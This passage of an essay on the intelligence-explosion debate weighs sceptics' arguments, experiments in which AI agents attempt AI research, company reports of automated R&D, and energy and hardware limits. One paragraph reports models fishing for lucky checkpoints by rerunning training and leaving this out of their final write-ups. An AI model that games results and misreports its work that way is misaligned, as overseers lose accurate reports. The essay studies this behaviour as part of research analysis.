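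Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, and careful researchers can catch mistakes before an experiment starts or end it early once the answer is clear. They can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But these savings help less if experiments have to grow along with the best AI models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model.

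Training also takes time, often several months for the largest models. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. If the first training run takes two months and each run takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the models better, so training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

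The loop could also stall if AI improves only some parts of the software. Suppose a system splits its computing power equally between two processes. If AI cuts the computing power needed for the first to almost nothing but can't improve the second, overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and while one lasts it could easily look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

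### Walsh's six reasons

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, accepts that machines may become more intelligent than people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he gives six reasons why they might still not improve explosively.

He points out that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster still wouldn't play chess. This is a good objection to arguments from speed alone. But a machine that has reached human level can already do research, and if it does a year's work in a day, its speed matters a great deal.

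Walsh also sees no reason why progress should take off at the level of human intelligence. That level probably isn't special in itself. The loop depends on machines becoming better than people at AI research, which could happen before or after they match people at everything else.

His next reason is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. A program that learns to play better Go doesn't become better at learning. That was true of most programs in 2016, but AI now works on learning methods too. Whitfill and Wu cite Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. This small gain shows that AI can improve the process that produces AI systems.

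Walsh adds that intelligence may have a ceiling, and that some problems get harder so fast that even exponential improvements in machines make little difference. Neither point shows that machines would stop near the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit, and designing a better AI doesn't require exact solutions to the hardest cases of every problem. Walsh's remaining reason, diminishing returns, is the strongest and is also central to Thorstad's case.

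### Chollet and the role of surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always tied to a situation, because a brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He noted that very few people with exceptionally high IQs make great discoveries, and argued that someone born ten thousand years ago with Einstein's brain wouldn't have discovered relativity. On this view, a cleverer machine would soon be limited by its surroundings rather than its brain.

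But AI systems doing research wouldn't have to start from nothing. They would have learned from a vast amount of human writing, and they could work in large groups on an AI company's computers. AI research already succeeds under these conditions. Chollet is right that intelligence can't replace everything else research needs. A shortage of chips for experiments could hold AI systems back, for example, but his argument doesn't show how soon that would happen.

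He also points out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing resources. However, the pace of science is hard to measure, and a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists, who take over twenty years to raise and educate. More efficient AI software, by contrast, immediately lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

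### Thorstad and diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that artificial agents will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until their general intelligence causes a break in human history. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. By 2014, the computer industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace.

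This shows diminishing returns, but it doesn't imply that r is below 1. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over the same period, so r was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for the price of computing power, though they warn that these may be too high, because factories also became cheaper to run as they grew and gained experience. Chips didn't improve explosively, even though an r of 5 is more than high enough, because better chips didn't increase the number of chip designers in proportion.

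Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement on tasks such as chess and Go. The Epoch index similarly rises by a roughly fixed number of points each time the computing power for training doubles. But if r exceeds 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, so a score that gains a fixed amount per doubling rises faster and faster. An explosion would be less dramatic with linear gains, but it could still happen.

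His demand for strong evidence is harder to answer, because an explosion would be an extraordinary event and estimates of r range from well below 1 to well above it. Estimates that varied are an equally weak basis for predicting an explosion and for ruling one out.

### Stopping it on purpose

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to keep building more intelligent machines. A highly intelligent machine might decide, for example, that creating a more intelligent successor wasn't in its interest. He is less sure that governments would intervene. When he discussed the idea at West Point, the American military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States wouldn't block such research, for fear that another country would succeed first.

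In Tadepalli's model, a government could prevent an explosion by limiting how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. If r is 1.07, slowing efficiency gains by about 6% would be enough. If r is 2.5, near the top of his range, the gains would have to slow by about 60%. Companies don't publish the data needed to tell which value is closer to the truth.

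## Whether an explosion needs general intelligence, and how far AI research is automated

The feedback loop requires only that machines can do AI research. For example, a program could design better training algorithms without being able to calm a crying child. Landgrebe and Smith argue in premises D1 to D4 that only an AGI could start a singularity, so if AGI is impossible, nobody has to worry about an explosion either.

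### Persuasion, programming and taste

D1 is the claim that a singularity would require an AI able to engineer a machine more intelligent than itself. This is reasonable as long as "an AI" can mean a large collection of different programs, and "more intelligent" can mean better at AI research. One program might write code while others design experiments or check the results.

According to D2, the AI would also need people's help at first to reach highly complex goals, and would have to communicate with them persuasively. AI companies need no persuading, though a machine with plans of its own might have to talk people into helping. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, AI systems that carry out long programming tasks by themselves. These agents have to report their results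 clearly, which is much easier than winning over a reluctant audience.

D3 is the claim that only an AGI could reach such goals. But the explosion that Eth and Davidson describe starts with systems that automate AI research, whatever else those systems can do. AI research suits machines better than most jobs do, because it takes place almost entirely on computers and an experiment often produces a score within hours. Even if no machine ever copes with the human world as well as people do, programs might still become far better than people at programming, mathematics and experiment, and use those skills to improve their successors faster and faster. It is less clear whether the result would count as a singularity, since machines that are bad at dealing with people might be easier to control, but the impossibility of AGI would no longer rule one out.

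The sceptic's best answer is that AI research takes more than these skills. Researchers talk about "taste", a sense of which problems matter, which ideas deserve a month's work, and whether a failed experiment means that the idea was bad or only that the test was. There is no rule book for this, and every worthwhile project is new in some respect. If taste requires general intelligence, people will have to stay in the loop, and their speed will limit it. Suppose people must still do a share h of the work, and machines do the rest s times as fast as before. A project then goes

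1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. If h is 10%, machines that work a hundred times as fast speed up the project about ninefold, and infinitely fast machines only tenfold. Progress would jump and then settle at a new pace.

This answer rescues D3 only if the human share never shrinks to nothing, and if the reason is that taste requires the kind of intelligence machines can't have. Neither condition is obviously true. Go players used to describe their best moves as intuition, and AlphaGo learned to make better ones. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that Go has a score a computer can work out. But AI research also has a score, which is how well the resulting model performs, though it is slower and more expensive to obtain. A program could use the results of many past ideas to learn which new ones are promising. Researchers can test whether current systems have learned this, and they began to in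 2026.

### Tests of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers were neither on the web nor in the training data. One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions then graded the agents' papers as they would for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

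The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, got crashed machines working again and ran hundreds of experiments, and the team had to step in only for a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

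The agents had plenty of ideas, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But they abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few statistics and concluded that no signal inside the model would help, which the grader Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that this agent consulted had noticed the same flaw. The agents usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

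This is good evidence for the sceptic, because what the agents lacked is very close to taste. But it covers only two questions, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the fault wasn't limited to one model. The AI reviewers' verdicts are evidence against the sceptic, because if machines can recognise bad research before they can produce good research, developers could use those verdicts as a reward in training. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the reviewers may reject everything, since neither paper was good enough to test whether they would accept good work.

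Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, including one at a major language-technology conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues explain that this proves little, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

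*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a numerically scored task in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

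GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after allowing for the method's slower training and for gains that broke the spirit of the task. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which can make a useless method look good by luck. Fable 5's working notes described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents had no single number to inflate.

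Epoch AI then tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They did better but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. This suggests that machines still lack some engineering skill as well as judgement, since these models had the right idea and couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had.

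The comparison is a little unfair to the machines, because Epoch AI picked a human idea that had already succeeded. Most human ideas for new training methods fail, and a typical team given the same computing time might not have matched SDPO either. The failure still matters, though, because an intelligence explosion depends on finding ideas that succeed.

Agents do better when they can improve an existing program gradually. The AI company Prime Intellect had them try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Without internet access, the best models closed part of the gap, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest. None found a fundamentally new method, and the most successful changes resembled published ones. Nobody knows how much progress in AI comes from such tuning and how much from new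 ideas. If most of it comes from tuning, the agents' lack of taste matters much less.

### What the companies report

AI companies report that machines now do much of their routine work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and now takes none, she can complete only twice as many projects.

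In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, its agents do three days' work for every day of work by a human researcher. Udinmwen reports that in November OpenAI found that agents could complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

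These figures are hard to compare because a day's work can mean anything from tidying up data to inventing a new architecture. The announcements can also be rosier than the technical documents. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page technical report on the models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), doesn't mention this. In it, OpenAI concluded that none of the models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

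The companies also describe the human role differently. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and the *Technical primer* published on 30 November by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives much the same account of the industry. Anthropic, according to The Decoder, says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions may still be the ones that matter most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. It says "We are not there yet", but warns that such an AI could arrive before most institutions are ready for it.

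### How much faster the research has become

An explosion depends on how fast the models improve, not on how busy the agents are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt by outsiders to measure this. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying test scores for released and unreleased models and data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

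The doubling that METR reported is a rough figure. The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents do best. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so nobody else can check the reasoning.

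A doubling would imply that the researchers themselves are working much faster than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Write c and s for what the two used to contribute to the growth rate. If computing keeps growing as before and total progress doubles, software progress must have sped up by a factor x, where

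c + x · s = 2(c + s), and so x = 2 + c/s

If computing previously contributed 50% to 100% as much as software, x is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so research effort is √(K · L), where K is experimental computing power and L is labour. If K grows as before, multiplying research effort by x requires multiplying L by x², or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work each day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

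That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge their own productivity poorly and the square depends on an assumption. Cotra's argument also contains a reason for doubt. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so a doubling doesn't by itself lead to a quadrupling.

How close AI has come to doubling the pace of Anthropic's research also matters for the company's own safety rules. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its risk report, the company gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed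 that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The dispute over a near-term explosion

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi thinks that predictions of superhuman AI by 2030 are "completely baseless". She argues that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build something more intelligent than people, because nobody knows how to build such a thing. In her view, anyone who knew would have built it already. She concludes that the forecasts give no rational basis for concern.

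The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026) that Hattiangadi's argument proves too much, because it would apply to any technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, Albert Einstein and Szilard had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, since nobody had built one.

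Häggström is right that people can have evidence that something is coming without knowing how to make it, and in this case they partly know how. Developers already make better models by training networks whose inner operations nobody specified. Hattiangadi's case would be stronger if she claimed only that the date is uncertain. Häggström's objection doesn't apply to Landgrebe and Smith, because they give a reason specific to minds and other complex systems.

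In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) bases his scepticism on measurements. He accepts that AI helps to improve itself and is already superhuman in some narrow areas, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. Keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed merely to stop progress from slowing. He expects very rapid progress without a sudden explosion, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

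Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself only if a 16-point gain on the Epoch index made research more than nine times as productive. If Naam measures strength in the same way, his figure implies that such a gain makes research only about 25% to 56% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and Cotra infers a tenfold one. Much of the disagreement about an explosion is therefore about how much AI helps researchers today, which companies could measure with controlled experiments.

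One of the points Naam made in September was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is the best evidence against that point. It also surprised some specialists. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and an extrapolation from one year at one company could easily be wrong.

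Others think the exact speed matters less. In an introduction to Naam's essay, the economics writer Noah Smith calls himself agnostic about an explosion and expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without one. Williams, a philosopher, favours what he calls responsible scepticism. Its supporters doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and transform the world at once, but don't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of the predicted changes, not their direction, and that none is decisive. He also cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

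Some of those who expect an explosion soon are trying to delay it. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped for a slowdown. A company's warnings about the power of its own product can also serve as advertising, and Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its June statement. METR was not selling shares, but it depended on Anthropic for its data.

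If Cotra and Mowshowitz are right, AI progress should keep speeding up through 2027, and agents should soon write papers that experts would accept. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more questions with newer models. If Naam is right, models will keep improving quickly, but companies will need ever more chips and ever better AI to maintain the pace.

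## What energy, heat and hardware limit

Physics limits computing, but the firmest limits are far beyond what today's computers reach. Computers also need electricity, turn nearly all of it into heat, and use chips that take years to design and manufacture. Some sceptics think that facts like these rule out AGI, or at least an intelligence explosion, whatever is true about minds and mathematics.

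### The minimum cost of a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit puts the cell into the same state whichever one it was in before, so two possibilities become one and the cell loses entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least

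E = kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Cooling the computer doesn't get round Landauer's limit. A refrigerator that moves heat from a chip at temperature T to a room at 300 kelvin needs work of at least (300/T − 1) times that heat, which brings the total back to at least k × 300 × ln 2 for each bit erased. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) raises this objection to hardware that runs at 0.015 kelvin, as some quantum computers do. A better option is to avoid erasing anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a reversible computation, whose inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs, has no known minimum energy requirement in classical physics. Today's AI chips aren't reversible, however, and speed also takes energy. According to *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), any computation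 that finishes in a finite time uses more energy than Landauer's limit.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a logic gate in a modern chip uses between a thousand and a million times as much energy as the limit each time it switches. For a whole token of a language model's output, it estimates a ratio of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, because producing one token takes about 10¹² arithmetic operations. Engineers can't hope for savings close to the per-token figure, because it compares the chip with a machine that erases only a few bits per token.

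Ordinary chips will reach practical limits much sooner. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. Storing a bit reliably probably takes ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy, and a single 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Their central estimate is that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips was improving by about 40% a year, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024). At that pace, they would reach the estimated limit in about 16 years.

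In the 1960s, Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a different bound from Einstein's E = mc² and quantum uncertainty. It limits a computer to c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, bits per second for each kilogram of its mass, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. A leading AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations a second, so this bound is far too loose to matter here.

### Fifty million brains

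The human brain runs on about 20 watts (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026). A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as about 50 million brains.

Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic and Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and runs on 1.1 gigawatts. That would power about 50 million brains at 20 watts each, but the site doesn't do the work of 50 million people. It uses nearly 1,600 watts for each H100 equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. Eth and Davidson's figure of 10²⁴ operations for a brain by the age of 30 works out at about 10¹⁵ a second, roughly what an H100 does. On this very rough comparison, the data centre needs about 80 times as much power as a brain for the same number of operations, and the same number of operations may not produce the same intelligence.

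Still, the human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts, so energy limits alone cannot rule out AGI. Even a machine that needed a thousand times as much power would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $1.60 an hour at eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

Cost matters more to what an AGI could do than to whether one is possible. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers the possibility that each robot under an AI's control would need 10,000 high-end chips. The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, each robot would need half a billion dollars of equipment, along with 16 megawatts of power. Such a machine could count as an AGI, but it would be far too expensive to replace many workers or to be copied into a large workforce of researchers.

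Heat also limits how far an explosion could go on Earth. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the worldwide total is now 30 gigawatts and doubles just as fast, in about 13 years it would equal 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. At that level, the heat would affect the climate nearly as strongly as all human activity does now. But with chips 200 times as efficient as today's, computing could grow to about eight million times what it is now before power use reached that level.

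### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the limits that matter are much closer. He is best known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the fact that a computer has to move data as well as calculate with it. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but fetching a number takes longer the further away it is, which is why a chip's large memory caches are slower than its small ones. Adding arithmetic units doesn't help if they sit idle until data arrives. He considers the transformer, the design behind current language models, close to the physical optimum for combining nearby and distant information.

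Dettmers also holds that linear progress takes exponentially growing resources in almost every field. For years, AI was partly shielded from this because its main processors, GPUs, were getting exponentially better. But he thinks their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and shorter number formats. He expected improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027, and gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". On this view, a superintelligence couldn't set off an intelligence explosion because it would find little left to improve. Dettmers also argues that a true AGI would have to do physical work, and he thinks the data to train robots for it will stay too expensive.

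Number formats illustrate his point. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that a large model trained 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, and that peak speed in use tripled, with little loss of accuracy. That is a large gain, but engineers can halve the number of bits only twice more, from four to two and then to one.

Dettmers's biological argument is weaker. He says human intelligence has reached a physical boundary because a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to feed two larger brains. Even if that is why human brains stopped growing, the limit doesn't apply to data centres. In an earlier forum comment, tim_dettmers wrote that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation on 20 watts because it would overheat. But an AGI doesn't have to be as compact as a brain, and engineers already spread chips over large buildings. If Ho and colleagues'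 central estimate is right, 20 watts could eventually support nearly 10¹⁷ simple operations a second, a hundred times the rough figure for the brain, though the chip would also need enough memory to use them.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that running trained models often uses less than 10%. Fu also called models a "lagging indicator", because those available in December 2025 had been trained on older hardware and much larger clusters were on the way.

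Using every chip fully would make training at most five times as efficient. The computing power behind the largest models grows by about that much in a year, so the gain would only postpone Dettmers's limit. Some of the idle capacity may also be unusable, because chips often sit idle for the reason he gives, that they are waiting for data. When the two men debated in January, in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed that AI agents were already very useful. Dettmers's doubts about AGI don't extend to these tools. He had just written that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

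### The forecast after a year

The claim that GPUs peaked in 2018 looks wrong. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025. Its measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 from 2020. Progress was uneven, with almost no improvement until mid-2024. The measure also uses the peak speeds that manufacturers advertise, which ignore the time chips spend waiting for data, Dettmers's concern.

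In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of the world's capacity to run AI agents that accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to its *Data Insights*, this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If moving data were becoming a tighter constraint, the capacity to run agents should have grown more slowly than raw computing capacity.

Models also kept improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reported in November that the best score on its capabilities index was still rising by 14 points a year, with no sign of the plateau that Dettmers had suspected. Epoch AI also found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August, up from 4% in April.

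Dettmers was right about the cost. During the steady rise of 14 points a year, the computing power used for training has grown fivefold a year and its cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would need about $525 billion in five years. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. Training runs cannot go on growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. Dettmers's second year lasts until December 2027, and Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which has begun shipping, will be a further test. But even if scaling stops then, that would show only that one way of improving AI had become too expensive, which is much less than the title of his essay claims.

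### Power, chips and waiting

Electricity is one of the tightest constraints. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). More efficient chips help, but most of the growth in computing power comes from using more electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its electrical capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies that computing power per watt rose by only about a third a year.

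New sites also take time to build, about two years for a gigawatt site by Epoch AI's estimate. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects to have a data centre more than twice as large by January 2028. If an intelligence explosion finished within months, it would have to use chips and power that companies had already installed or were about to finish installing.

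Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that demand for chips continues to exceed supply. Production can sometimes rise quickly. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. Memory production is harder to expand quickly, because three companies make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a new factory takes years. Money is less of a constraint for now. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and a study of the company in August concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the largest cloud companies were on course to invest more than their operations bring in.

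Better software can relax several of these constraints by getting more out of the same hardware. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. For example, in January Dettmers's own team, which had started with 32 GPUs and five researchers, released a method for training small coding agents. With about 19 GPU-days of computing, the method generates enough practice material from a company's private code for a small model to match, at least on that code, the larger model that taught it. Dettmers says reproducing the best earlier open-source result this way costs $500.

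Savings like these rarely reduce total demand. *Photons = Tokens* compares cheaper AI to James Watt's steam engine, which burned less coal for the same work, so people used it for many more things. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. This growth in demand matters less for an intelligence explosion, because a company could give its own AI researchers priority over its customers.

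AI might help design better chips and plan construction, but people and machines still have to make the chips, pour the concrete, connect sites to the grid and bring memory factories into production.

Better hardware and software can speed up some AI experiments more than others. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds of attempts at tasks. About 2,200 rounds fit into three months if each takes an hour, but only 90 if each takes a day. More chips allow more attempts per round without adding rounds, a problem that the forum writer Vladimir Nesov describes for training on older, slower hardware. Faster chips and more efficient models shorten the attempts, and a better training method may need fewer attempts. But when the task itself involves waiting for a laboratory result or a customer's reply, faster software saves little time. Testing whether an agent stays reliable over a month of real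 work takes a month, unless researchers can trust a simulation instead.
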